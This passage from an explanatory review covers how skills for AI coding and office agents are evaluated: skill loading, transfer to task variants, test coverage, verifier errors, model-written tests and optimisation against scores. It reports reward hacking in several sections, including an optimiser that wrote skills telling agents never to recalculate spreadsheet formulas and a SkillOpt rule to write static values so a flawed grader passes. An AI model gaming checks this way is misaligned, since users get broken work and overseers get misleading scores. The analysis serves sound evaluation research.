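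One reason is that agents often leave the skills unopened. When Claude was given the curated skills, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when there were also distractors. In the hardest condition, it opened any skill in 16% of runs. The other 84% were in effect runs without a skill, so the score could hardly have differed much from the baseline. The Decoder's *Agent skills look great in benchmarks but fall apart under realistic conditions* reports that the web company Vercel had the same problem earlier. Its agents ignored the available skill in 56% of test cases, and the pass rate was the same as with no documentation. When Vercel put the information in a plain text file that the agent always sees, every test passed, compared with 79% for the best result with a skill.

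Agents also miss useful skills when they have to search for them. The team tried several search methods, and the best let the agent write its own queries, read the results and search again. On average, this method placed only 65.5% of a task's curated skills in the top five results, compared with 47.0% for a single search using the task description.

The realism of the hardest condition is debatable. Someone who installs a skill because it covers their job doesn't ask an agent to search 34,000 folders. Their situation is closer to the second or third row of the table, where Claude still gains 8 to 16 points. The last search condition also depends on the contents of two public directories, and SkillsBench tasks are specialised enough that neither may hold a good match. Newer agents may also recognise useful skills more reliably. In SkillsBench's own figures, Codex with GPT-5.5 opened at least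 one of a task's skills in 99.2% of runs, though Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in only 46.4%.

There is some evidence that skills can help a little with tasks they weren't written for. Liu and colleagues repeated the search on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that weren't designed with skills in mind. Claude's pass rate rose from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%.

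The team also let agents rewrite the skills they had found. Before its real attempt, the agent tried the task, judged its own work without access to the verifier, and combined the useful parts of the skills into new ones. Claude's score rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but slipped from 38.4% to 37.9% when it didn't. Kimi's score fell from 33.5% to 26.7% with the curated skills included. Any gains may come partly from the practice attempt, which the baseline agent didn't get. Still, the results suggest that much of a curated skill's value lies in its fit to the task, and that an agent can restore some of that fit if the collection contains the right material.

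### Changing the task after the skill is finished

A more direct way to find out whether a skill depends on its original scenarios is to freeze the skill and change the task. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *VISE*, did this with skills from several systems that write or revise skills automatically. Each system had developed its skills on the original SkillsBench tasks. The team then made 233 variants from 81 of those tasks:

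- In 81 variants the representation changes. The job is the same, but the file paths, field names or file formats are different.
- In 71 variants the instance changes, so the agent does the same job on other data. One task asks for a security audit of the packages that a program depends on, and its variant has a different list of packages.
- In 81 variants several linked requirements change. For example, one original task asks for the largest part in a 3D scan and its mass. The variant counts only parts that are made of certain materials and have their centre between 40 and 60 centimetres along one axis. The agent has to filter the parts before choosing the largest, or it will weigh the wrong one.

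Nobody revised the skills for the variants. The scores below are average rewards out of 100. They include partial credit, so they aren't pass rates.

| Source of the skill | Original tasks | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 41.70 | 41.09 |
| SkillEvolver | 62.78 | 53.81 |
| Trace Evo | 61.82 | 58.84 |
| Self-Refine | 60.46 | 58.55 |
| SkillRevise | 57.57 | 54.36 |
| SkillLearn | 55.11 | 57.80 |
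| CoEvoSkills | 49.44 | 36.60 |
| SPARK | 38.78 | 42.26 |
| Skill-Creator | 37.70 | 41.76 |

Agents without a skill scored almost the same on both sets, so the variants are about as hard as the originals. Difficulty therefore does not explain the fall in CoEvoSkills' score. Its skills helped on the tasks they came from, but on the variants agents did worse with them than with no skill. SkillEvolver's skills still helped on the variants, but their gain over baseline runs on the same tasks fell from about 25 points to about 12. Self-Refine's skills kept most of their gain, which was roughly 19 points on the originals and 17 on the variants.

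The task sets differ slightly between methods. The original averages cover between 81 and 86 tasks, and CoEvoSkills and SPARK have results for only 221 of the 233 variants. Gaps of a point or two between methods therefore mean little. But the missing variants can't account for what happened to CoEvoSkills. Even with a perfect 100 on all 12 of them, its average would be 39.9, still below the baseline. Luck is a better objection. A deficit of about five points over 221 variants could be partly chance, so it's safer to conclude that the original gain vanished than that the skills now do harm. (The size of that original gain is uncertain as well. The paper puts it at about 10 points in one place, while the averages in the table imply about 8.)

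CoEvoSkills' skills lowered the reward most on the variants with new data, by 9.5 points. This is the worst place for a skill to fail, because nearly every user brings new data. The linked requirements were hardest for Self-Refine and three of the other methods. Self-Refine gained 14.4 points there, against 19.7 when only the representation changed. A skill with a fixed sequence of steps can handle a renamed file more easily than it can handle a rule that changes the sequence.

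The VISE system revises a skill by comparing the instructions with the scripts in the folder, without using test results. When the team applied it to skills from four of the other methods, average success on the variants rose from 46–49% to 61–67%. The inventors ran this test themselves, on variants they had made, but the improvement is large. It suggests that the poor transfer is at least partly due to how people or programs revise skills and isn't a fixed limit of the format.

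### Several instances of one task

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built this kind of check into their benchmark, *SkillLearnBench*. It has 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench. Each task has two to six instances with different data, numbers or wording, for 100 instances in all. A model writes a skill after seeing one instance, and an agent then uses that skill on every instance. They chose tasks that need skills, keeping only those that an agent failed at least half the time without one. Agents averaged 10.2% without skills, 74.5% with skills written by people, and between 27% and 31% with skills from four automatic methods.

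Most of the automatically written skills worked on some instances of a task and failed on others, so a test on a single instance could have made such a skill look either perfect or useless. Agents did about as well on the other instances as on the seed, or slightly better, so the results don't support the explanation that the skills fit the seed too closely. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the skills failed to capture the core logic of the task, which an agent needs on every instance.

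This conflicts with the simplest reading of the CoEvoSkills result, but the two experiments differ in ways that could explain it. Zhong and colleagues' methods wrote a skill in one pass or revised it once or twice, which left little opportunity to fit it to the seed. Their instances also keep the task's structure unchanged, unlike the linked requirements in the VISE experiment. And a seed that happened to be harder than the other instances would hide some overfitting. A skill that scores well on one example, then, has not necessarily just memorised it.

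Showing the writer more instances of a task does not reliably solve the problem either. In a small trial with one model and three office tasks, Zhong and colleagues gave the writer one, three or five instances before it wrote the skill. Accuracy was 56.7% with one, 23.3% with three and 27.8% with five. They think the model wrote vaguer instructions to suit all the instances. Using several instances is more clearly useful for testing a skill than for writing it.

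### Counting the behaviours that tests exercise

New instances show whether a skill copes with variations on a job that somebody has already thought to test. They don't reveal which jobs nobody has tested. For that, a reviewer can list the behaviours that the skill documents and count how many of them the tests exercise. The result is the skill's test coverage:

test coverage = behaviours that at least one test exercises / behaviours that the skill documents

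Programmers have long measured what share of a program's lines their tests execute. Test coverage for a skill is harder to measure because somebody has to decide what counts as one behaviour in a page of ordinary prose.

*Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba Cloud measures the share of a skill's behaviours that its tests exercise. For example, an agent using a skill for putting an application online checks whether the customer already has a suitable private network, asks whether to use it or create a new one, follows the customer's choice, installs the application, and confirms that people can reach it. In one test, a customer who has a suitable network asks for the application to be installed and chooses to use that network. This test exercises four of the skill's six behaviours: the check, the choice of the existing network,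 the installation and the final confirmation. It leaves out choosing a new network and creating it, so coverage is 67%. Adding a second test, in which the customer asks for a new network, would bring coverage to 100%.

At Alibaba Cloud, three separate sessions of a language model each read the whole skill folder and propose a list of behaviours. A program merges the lists and keeps even the items that only one session found, since the others may have overlooked them. Human reviewers correct the merged list. The model then proposes which behaviours each test exercises, and the reviewers correct that too. They finish all this before anyone runs the skill. A behaviour counts for a test only if every agent following the instructions would have to perform it, so the author gets no credit for something an agent might happen to do.

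Alibaba Cloud won't test whether a skill works until its coverage reaches 80%, and recommends 90%. Si and colleagues report the first assessments of 157 skills, before any fixes were made in response. Median coverage was 91.3%, and 67 skills (42.7%) had full coverage. But 57 skills (36.3%) fell below 80%, and the lowest tenth had about 39% or less. Reviewers also found gaps in 75 skills that passed.

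These figures describe the tests, not the skills, so a skill with 39% coverage may still work well. Si and colleagues, who all work for Alibaba Cloud, don't report how often the reviewers agreed or whether authors who filled the gaps ended up with better skills. If some authors knew about the gate and wrote their tests to meet it, coverage could be lower at companies without one.

Tan and colleagues measured coverage on SkillsBench by examining what agents did in their runs. They turned 202 skills into 4,283 instructions of the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that". For example, an agent that adds calculated values to a spreadsheet must use Excel formulas. A run covers this instruction if the agent adds calculated values, whether or not it uses formulas. If the agent adds none, the run provides no evidence about whether it follows the instruction.

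Across five pairings of model and harness, the runs covered only 38.7% to 45.5% of the instructions on average. Successful runs covered 50% to 61%, and unsuccessful ones 42% to 48%. (Tan and colleagues must have weighted the skills differently in the two calculations, since an overall average can't be lower than the averages of both groups.) A pass on SkillsBench is therefore evidence about perhaps half of a skill. For example, an agent may pass a task by using only the part of a PDF skill that extracts text, which leaves the part that fills in forms untested.

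A language model assigned these labels. On a sample of 359 cases, it agreed with human reviewers 88.6% of the time about whether a run covered an instruction, while two humans agreed with each other 98.1% of the time. Errors at that rate could shift the coverage figures by several percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 40% and full coverage.

Low coverage limits what a SkillsBench score can show about a general-purpose skill that someone downloads for a job outside the benchmark. It is not a defect by the benchmark's own standards, because SkillsBench was not designed to exercise every instruction in a skill.

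### What coverage misses

A skill could have 100% coverage and a success rate of zero, because coverage doesn't require the agent to do anything right. Si and colleagues note that an agent can perform a covered behaviour with the wrong settings, or under a test too weak to detect the mistake. Tan and colleagues count an instruction as covered even when the agent breaks it, which happens often. Agents followed 73.3% of the applicable instructions in successful runs and 69.5% in unsuccessful ones. Coverage also involves no comparison with a baseline, so it doesn't show whether the agent would do just as well without the skill.

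Another weakness of the measure is that a skill's author controls the denominator. In the network example, an author with 67% coverage could write the missing test, but they could also delete the option of creating a new network. Coverage would then rise to 100%, because the original test covers all four remaining behaviours, but customers without a network would get no help. Adding a useful instruction for cleaning up after a failed installation, on the other hand, lowers coverage from 4 out of 6 to 4 out of 7 until somebody tests it.

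Shorter skills often work better, so a reviewer can't treat every deletion as a trick. In SkillsBench, tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points, those with standard-length skills gained 21.5, and those with the most exhaustive skills gained 0.7. The tasks differ in other ways too, so length may not be the cause, but cutting a skill down can improve it. The reviewer has to check whether users still need what the author removed. If they don't, the author should also narrow the description, so that agents stop opening the skill for jobs it no longer covers.

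A list drawn from the skill also can't include situations that its author never thought of. If the instructions don't mention what to do when the customer lacks permission to create a network, no reviewer will mark that behaviour as untested. The missing scenarios have to come from other sources, such as the jobs promised in the description, requests from real users, or records of past failures.

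Coverage also measures behaviours one at a time, but some failures appear only when behaviours are combined. One test might check that an agent can filter the parts of a 3D scan by material, and another that it can find the largest part. Together they would fully cover both instructions, but an agent that always looks for the largest part first could pass both. It would fail only on a task like the VISE variant, where the order matters. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten independent yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 of them. Testers have to choose the combinations that users are most likely to meet or where a failure would do the most damage, and an author who chooses alone can again favour the ones that suit the skill.

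## Verifiers that check too little

A test can exercise every behaviour in a skill and still pass wrong work if its verifier checks only part of what the task requires. If a skill improves only the part that the verifier checks, the score rises but users get no benefit.

### Two errors, and how they distort a gain

A verifier can be wrong in two ways, by passing wrong work or by failing right work:

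| | The work is right | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes it | correct pass | false pass |
| Verifier fails it | false failure | correct failure |

Let a be the share of wrong work that the verifier passes, and b the share of right work that it fails. If the agent truly succeeds in a share p of its runs, then

measured success rate = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a

The first term is the right work that passes and the second is the wrong work that passes.

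Suppose a skill helps an agent write monthly sales reports. The verifier checks that the report exists, has the required columns and has a number in every total, but it doesn't add up the totals. The agent gets 40 reports out of 100 right with or without the skill, and the verifier wrongly fails 5% of those, so 38 right reports pass. Without the skill, only 10% of the 60 wrong reports pass, because most of them also have missing columns or blank totals. The measured success rate is 38 + 6 = 44%. The skill teaches the agent to use the required columns and fill in every total, so 60% of the wrong reports now pass, and the measured rate rises to 38 + 36 = 74%. The measured gain is 30 points, while true success stays at 40%. The skill may even do harm, because a wrong total is harder to notice in a tidy report.

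This happens only because the skill changes how often wrong work passes. If a and b are the same with and without the skill, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured gain = true gain × (1 − a − b)

If a verifier's error rates, a and b, are the same with and without the skill, it shrinks a real gain but can't create a false one. This holds as long as a and b add up to less than 1, as they do for any verifier that is better than guessing. Comparing with a baseline rules out a false gain only when the skill leaves these rates unchanged, and a skill that teaches the agent to satisfy the check changes them.

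A verifier that fails correct work can also make a skill seem to help when it doesn't. Suppose 60% of reports are correct with or without the skill, and the verifier fails all the incorrect ones. Without the skill, it also fails 30% of the correct ones because they call a column "Revenue" instead of "Sales", though the task never specified the name. The measured pass rate is then 42%. A skill that happens to use "Sales" raises it to 60%, though the reports are no better. This is more likely when one person writes the task, the verifier and the skill.

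### The spreadsheet grader

Something similar to the sales example has happened with real spreadsheets. A workbook file stores each formula's text and the value the spreadsheet program last calculated for it. If an agent edits the text with a script, the file has no up-to-date value until a program recalculates the workbook.

In the benchmark SpreadsheetBench v2, an agent edits an Excel workbook, and a verifier compares the result with a reference workbook cell by cell. The original verifier compared the stored values without recomputing the formulas. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its skill optimiser, a system that repeatedly rewrites skills based on their scores, found this defect when set to maximise the benchmark score. The optimiser exploited it by writing a skill that told the agent to repair the text of the formulas and never to recalculate.

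When an agent follows that advice, its score doesn't depend on whether the repaired formulas work, because nothing runs them. A user who opens the workbook and recalculates it could get entirely different numbers. The advice can only have raised scores if recalculating sometimes lowered them. One likely reason is that some of the benchmark's reference workbooks store values that differ from what a fresh recalculation gives, so an agent that recalculated correctly would fail to match them.

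Testing the skill on held-out tasks would not have exposed the grader's defect, because the same grader scores those tasks. In the current version of the system, the optimiser's machine receives neither the held-out tasks nor their scores. Huang and colleagues point out that even if this isolation works perfectly, a flawed grader can still push the skill in a direction nobody wanted. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Grades the Grader?* that systems that revise their own skills assume a reliable metric already exists.

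The team changed the grader so that it opens the saved workbook in the office program LibreOffice, recalculates every formula and compares the result with the reference. If the recalculation fails, the run counts as a grader failure and receives no score. The team also had to drop tasks it could not grade fairly, including some with inconsistent reference workbooks, and kept 218 of 297. Skills still improved results under the stricter grader. An agent passed 81 of 312 held-out runs without a skill and 126 with skills from the current optimiser, a rise of 14.4 percentage points.

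All of this comes from the developers' report on their own system. They have little reason to invent a fault in their earlier version, but describing one also gives them a good way to introduce its successor. The 14.4 points deserve more caution than the account of the defect.

The problem extends well beyond one spreadsheet benchmark. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley found an agent could score highly on major agent benchmarks without solving their tasks.

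### Tests that a model writes for itself

Someone who wants a skill for a new job often has no verifier at all, so an obvious shortcut is to have a language model write one. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*, built a system that does this. It researches a task on the web, writes skills, and revises them against tests from a separate model session. That session can see the agent's output files but not its reasoning, and neither session sees the benchmark's real tests. On 84 SkillsBench tasks, the team compared the verdicts of the model-written tests with those of the real ones:

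| | Real tests pass | Real tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written tests pass | 33 | 25 |
| Model-written tests fail | 8 | 18 |

The model-written tests and the real tests disagreed on 33 tasks. If the real tests are correct, the model-written tests passed 25 of the 43 wrong solutions (58%) and failed 8 of the 41 right ones (20%). The measured success rate was 69% with the model-written tests and 49% with the real tests. Error rates like these shrink a true gain to about 0.22 of its size (1 − 0.58 − 0.20), so a gain of 10 points would show up as about 2.

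The false passes were of three kinds. In 12, the work passed most of the real tests, 81% on average, but SkillsBench gives credit only when every test passes. In another 11, the work had a valid structure but wrong or incomplete content, such as a well-formed data file with incorrect numbers, and passed about half the real tests. In the last two, a chemical similarity search and a code translation, the work passed none of the real tests, and the model lacked the knowledge to write a meaningful check. Of the eight false failures, three came from one or two overly strict checks. In the other five, the test procedure broke down, mostly on unusual jobs such as security patches and proof assistants.

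The model typically wrote 3.4 times as many test functions as the benchmark has, so a shortage of tests was not the cause. On a sample of 15 tasks, another model judged that the written tests addressed 88.9% of the purposes of the benchmark's tests. But many of the extra tests checked format, data types and plausible ranges, which incorrect work can pass. A test can also have the right purpose, such as checking a figure, but contain the wrong expected value.

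The generated tests in Yan and colleagues' paper agree with the real ones on 61% of tasks, while a verifier that marked every task as failed would agree on 51%. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the generated tests follow the true outcomes closely enough to decide on their own which skills to accept. Some of the disagreements may be ordinary variation between runs, because the generated tests checked work from the sessions that wrote the skills, while the real tests checked later runs with the finished skills.

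Weak tests may still help improve a skill. On SocialMaze, a set of social-reasoning problems, revising skills against generated tests raised the average score from 74.5% to 80.8%. But an agent with no skill scored 81.6%, so the revisions mostly recovered the performance lost by using the unrevised skills. Adding web research raised the score to 82.7%.

Other researchers find that model-written verifiers err mainly in the opposite direction, by rejecting valid solutions. *Veritas* (2026) tested several systems that generate verifiers on 33 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Its own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by construction, but rejected 97% of submissions in which the agent had done nothing. A missing verdict counted as an error. *VerifierBench* (2026) also found that generated verifiers were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting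 invalid ones in all 36 configurations it tried.

The type of wrong work probably explains part of the conflict. The wrong work in *Veritas* was either empty or a correct submission that somebody had cut short or corrupted, and both kinds are easy to reject. In the OpenSkill comparison, it came from agents that had tried to do the job, and it looked much more like correct work. Those agents also kept revising until they passed the generated tests or ran out of attempts, which removes visible failures and leaves the errors that the tests miss. A verifier's error rates therefore depend on the submissions used to measure them, and a rate from deliberately broken files doesn't show how the verifier will handle the more plausible mistakes of an agent with a skill.

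### Passing by luck or by a poor route

Final files also don't show how the agent arrived at them. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined how coding agents without skills arrived at theirs. It began with 2,614 trajectories from eight models on 60 of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The analysis required at least five passing runs per task, which left 47 tasks with 1,136 passing runs in total.

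Their program labels each step as exploring the code, changing it, verifying the change or bookkeeping. It merges successful runs of the same task into a map of known routes, always leaving out the run it is scoring. The score reflects how much of a known route the run covers and how orderly it is, with penalties for looping or repeating an action that has just failed. The program rated 20.2% of the passing runs "ideal", 69.1% "solid" and 10.7% "lucky". The lucky share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

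Most of the 122 lucky passes are not false passes:

| Kind of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that the tests failed to catch | 41 |
| Short fix that the agent never verified | 19 |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Only the incomplete fixes, which make up 3.6% of all passing runs, clearly involve a narrow verifier. This figure doesn't estimate the false pass rate, because an agent can also work methodically towards a wrong fix that the tests miss. An agent that finds a correct fix by trial and error has still fixed the bug. Its method matters mainly because trial and error may take more work or fail on the next run.

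The 10.7% also depends on the team's cutoffs. The team set the cutoff for "lucky" at the value that best separated passing runs from failing ones in a separate pilot set, and chose the cutoff for "ideal" by convention. Because the map consists of passing runs, a bad shortcut that many agents share would look like a normal route. A skill could spread such a shortcut to every agent.

### Recomputing, hiding and varying the tests

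The most direct remedy is for the verifier to compute the answer itself, so that it doesn't depend on a number the agent supplied. In the sales example, it would calculate the totals from the raw data. *EvoSkill v2*'s grader now does the equivalent for formulas. This works when a program can compute the right answer.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) presents a test suite for coding agents in which one task asks for a program that simulates fluid flow. This normally means dividing the space into a grid and calculating the flow at each point. A 134-line program with no grid received full marks. It evaluated formulas from the task's specification and reported zero for a diagnostic it should have calculated. The three strongest models wrote real simulations, but since full marks didn't require one, their scores weren't evidence that they could.

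Hiding the tests makes it harder to tailor a skill to them. The current EvoSkill system hides the grader's code and any description of how it grades from the optimiser. But an optimiser that receives a score after every revision can still learn something about a test it has never seen. Hidden tests also need to follow from the task as written. If a test requires a column name that the task doesn't mention, a correct answer can fail.

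Varied tests change the inputs, so an answer that fits only one case fails in others. For the fluid task, the verifier could include a flow whose answer doesn't appear in the specification. For a workbook, it could change an input, recalculate and check whether the results change as they should. That would expose an agent that typed the correct number into a cell instead of a formula, which a single recalculation might miss.

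If a wrong shortcut has a 50% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only about 3% of the time. But the tests must catch different errors. Five checks of a report's layout are little better than one, and the many tests in the OpenSkill comparison had this weakness.

### Checking the route as well as the result

An outcome check examines the final files, and a process check examines the trajectory. A process check on the spreadsheet skill could have required the agent to recalculate the workbook after its last edit. Process checks could also catch an agent that skips a required confirmation before deleting data, even if nothing goes wrong that time.

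*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built 842 tasks around published skills and checked both outcome and process requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 with skills met every outcome requirement on 40.9% of tasks and every process requirement on 27.7%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 12.6% and 2.4%. Checking outcomes alone would therefore miss many departures from the prescribed procedure.

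However, an agent that departs from the procedure is not necessarily making a mistake. The team drafted its requirements by comparing a run with the skill to a run without it and noting what the skill added. Process requirements written this way measure whether the agent follows the skill, even if the skill is harmful. For the spreadsheet skill, the method might have produced a requirement never to recalculate. Two experts corrected the drafts, and reviewers later gave the process requirements average ratings of about 4.5 out of 5 on criteria that included independence from any one implementation. These checks offer some protection, but process requirements are safer when they are based on what the job needs.

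A good-looking trajectory also can't replace an outcome check. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026), people read the execution logs of SkillsBench runs without knowing the official results. On average, they rated the progress of passing runs at 8.86 out of 10 and failing runs at 7.88. The logs often don't show the final state of the files, which is what the official verifier inspects.

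### Partial credit against a checklist

Pass-or-fail scoring treats a run that meets nearly every requirement the same as one that meets none. Qin and colleagues therefore had a model turn the instructions and tests of 87 SkillsBench tasks into checklists, with 713 items in all. A second model reads a run's log and marks each item as satisfied, violated or impossible to decide. The score is

partial credit = satisfied items / (satisfied items + violated items)

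A variant adds the official verdict as one more item, so a failed run can't get full marks. In one sales-data task, three failed runs met three, five and nine of the nine requirements in the log. With the official verdict as a tenth item, they score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9.

The checklists also give a rough measure of how much the SkillsBench verifiers miss. Existing tests cover 82.3% of the items. A program could check another 14.9%, but nobody had written one, and the remaining 2.8% need human or model judgement. So the verifiers may leave more than a sixth of the stated requirements unchecked. This estimate depends on how a model divided each task into items, which don't all matter equally.

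Partial credit can show changes that don't appear in pass rates. Qin and colleagues matched 1,946 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent had a skill. Both runs failed in 879 pairs. Among these, partial credit was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%, so the skills made little difference on balance in these pairs. Since repeated runs can differ by chance, many of the rises and falls may have nothing to do with the skill.

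The choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring can change the conclusion about which agents benefit from skills. These are the outcome scores from *SkillForgeBench*, without and with skills:

| Model | Partial credit | Gain | Every requirement met | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.8% → 85.7% | 5.9 | 21.7% → 40.9% | 19.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.9% → 84.1% | 7.2 | 20.0% → 36.8% | 16.8 |
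| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3% → 70.0% | 5.7 | 6.8% → 12.6% | 5.8 |

Skills help Opus and Haiku about equally when tasks are scored with partial credit, but they help Opus more than three times as much when every requirement has to be met. Most of that difference could come from the all-or-nothing scoring, though Li and colleagues infer that stronger models make better use of skills. If each task had six independent requirements, and each was met at the partial-credit rate, skills would raise that rate from 79.8% to 85.7% for Opus and from 64.3% to 70.0% for Haiku. The chance of meeting all six would then rise from 25.8% to 39.6% for Opus, a gain of 13.8 points, and from 7.1% to 11.8% for Haiku, a gain of 4.7 points.

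Partial credit can give a high score to useless work. A sales report with the right columns and months but the wrong totals could score 0.9. To address this, an evaluator can mark some requirements as essential and fail any run that violates one. Mistakes in the tests behind the checklist also carry over into the score, and an optimiser that uses the score as a target may pass the checks without meeting the requirements they represent. Partial credit is better for finding where a skill helps than for deciding whether the skill is good enough.

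### When strict checks reject good work

All these remedies give correct work more ways to fail. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of correct work, and the errors are independent, five checks together reject about 10% of it and twenty reject about 33%.

Such errors are common. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed failure verdicts from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites and desktop programs. It classified 15.3% of the verdicts as wrong. In 10.7% the verifier had rejected valid work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One agent correctly listed the five book recommendations it had been asked for but still failed. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* found 28 defects in the suite's verifiers, of which 24 made correct work fail and only two let wrong work pass.

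The objection is a good reason to test the verifier before relying on it. SkillsBench already requires a reference solution to pass, but one passing solution doesn't show whether the verifier accepts other methods. The same audit led to another safeguard, in which somebody follows the agent's specification exactly on every case and records how accurate the result is. If that result falls outside the verifier's tolerance, the tolerance is too tight. *VerifierBench* recommends checking each acceptance condition against the task's requirements, because many of the faulty verifiers it examined imposed conditions that the task didn't justify. Models had written these verifiers and had often tested them only on solutions that met those conditions.

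An evaluator can also keep an imperfect verifier and correct for its errors. Somebody checks a random sample of the passes and a random sample of the failures, and then

true success rate ≈ (share of runs that pass × share of passes that are right) + (share of runs that fail × share of failures that are right)

In the sales example, 74% of reports with the skill pass, and a reviewer would find about 51% of those passes and 8% of the failures right. Overall, that makes about 40% of the reports right (0.74 × 0.51 + 0.26 × 0.08). Without the skill, about 86% of the passes and 4% of the failures are right, which also gives about 40% overall, so the 30-point gain disappears. The reviewer needs samples from both conditions because the skill may have changed the verifier's error rates. The correction also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two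 models and two groups of people reviewed the same 104 failure verdicts, and the share they called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

Process checks can also penalise an unusual method that works. In Sahoo and colleagues' study, a rule that failed every lucky pass would have rejected the 15 runs that were valid but unusual. It would also have rejected the 42 runs that reached a working fix by repeated attempts, which a user may be happy with.

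A run should fail on its process only when the step at issue matters in itself. An agent that deletes customer records without asking has done something wrong even if the records turn out to be duplicates. The steps also matter when a skill exists to make agents follow a company's procedure, because following it is part of the job. For other departures from the expected steps, the outcome should decide whether the run passes, and a low process score is a reason for someone to read the trajectory.

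## What happens when a skill is optimised against its score

A skill optimiser can try dozens of versions of a skill, while a person revising it by hand might try a few. The optimiser keeps the versions that score higher. Some of these are real improvements, but others score higher because of lucky runs, habits that suit only the practice tasks, or gaps in the verifier.

### One round in SkillOpt

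Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, present an optimiser for skills that consist of a single document. Before it starts, they divide a benchmark's tasks into three sets. SkillOpt learns from the training tasks and uses the validation tasks to decide which revisions to keep. The test tasks play no part until the end, when they supply the reported score. One round goes like this:

1. An agent with the current skill attempts a batch of training tasks, 40 by default. The harness records the trajectories and the verifier scores them.
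2. A second language model reads the trajectories in groups of eight, with failures and successes kept apart. It proposes new or corrected instructions based on the failures, and looks to the successes for behaviour worth preserving. Reading several trajectories together makes it less likely to write a rule for one odd case.
3. The model merges the proposals, drops duplicates and ranks the rest. SkillOpt applies only the top few, at most four early on and two later. Each edit adds, deletes or replaces a piece of text.
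4. The agent attempts the validation tasks with the revised skill.
5. If the revised skill scores higher than the current one, it takes its place. A tie isn't enough. When SkillOpt rejects a revision, it keeps a record of the edits and of how far the score fell, so that the model can avoid proposing them again.

SkillOpt makes four passes, called epochs, through the training tasks by default. After each epoch, it also compares the old and new skills on the same 20 training tasks and writes longer-term advice into a protected part of the document. That advice must also pass the validation test.

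In the six example runs that the paper describes in detail, SkillOpt accepted only one to four revisions per benchmark, and the finished skills were at most 1,995 tokens long. The gains were still large. For example, GPT-5.5's test score rose from 41.8% to 80.7% on SpreadsheetBench, the predecessor of the workbook-editing benchmark with the faulty grader.

### Goodhart's law and three ways to raise a score

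Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. For skills, the measure is usually the pass rate. A higher pass rate is decent evidence of a better skill when nobody has tuned the skills to the test. An optimiser weakens that connection because it keeps any change that raises the pass rate, whether or not the change improves the skill.

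Three different things can go wrong, and they need different remedies:

- **Lucky scores.** Runs vary by chance, so the version with the highest score is partly the version with the best luck.
- **Fitting the training tasks.** The optimiser writes rules that really do help with the tasks it learns from, but not with others.
- **Exploiting the verifier.** The optimiser finds a way to make work pass without making it better.

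An evaluator can tell them apart by testing the finished skill again under different conditions:

| Cause of the high score | Same tasks, new runs | New tasks, same verifier | New tasks, corrected verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky runs | falls | falls | falls |
| Fit to the training tasks | stays high | falls | falls |
| Exploited verifier | stays high | stays high | falls |

SkillOpt's results contain a likely case of the last kind. One rule in its finished spreadsheet skill has the agent "write evaluated static values", meaning it puts plain numbers in cells instead of formulas. Yang and colleagues explain that the rule applies when the grader reads cell values, even if the task mentions formulas. They present it as something useful the optimiser learned.

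Writing a plain number instead of a formula helps the score because a grader that reads only stored values can fail a correct formula that nobody has recalculated. Part of the gain may therefore come from avoiding false failures. But someone who asks for a formula usually wants the result to update when the inputs change, which a plain number doesn't do.

The rule passed the validation test, and the test tasks couldn't expose it either. Even moving a skill to another harness doesn't help. A spreadsheet skill that SkillOpt developed in Codex raised GPT-5.5's score in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%, and Yang and colleagues list writing static values among the procedures that seem to carry over. That is no surprise if the same grader scores the work in both places. (Nobody has measured how much of the gain this one rule accounts for.)

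### The best of ten equal skills

Luck is the easiest of the three to calculate. Suppose an optimiser writes ten versions of a skill, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing any task whichever version it uses. The optimiser tests each version once on 20 tasks. Most versions will score between 40% and 60%, but the best of the ten will score about 67% on average. On fresh tasks, that version will average 50%, like the other nine.

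A formula gives the approximate size of the effect:

expected best score ≈ p + m × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true success rate, n is the number of tasks, and m depends on how many versions compete. It is about 1.54 for ten versions and 2.51 for a hundred. With ten versions and 20 tasks, the formula gives 50% + 1.54 × 11.2%, or 67%. A hundred equal versions push the best score up to about 77%. With ten versions and 200 tasks, it is only 55%.

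Selecting the top scorer is still useful. Suppose five of the ten versions succeed 40% of the time and the other five 60%. The top scorer will be one of the better five about 97% of the time, but its score will average about 73% when its true rate is at most 60%. The optimiser can therefore use the test to choose a version, but needs a new test to measure how good that version is.

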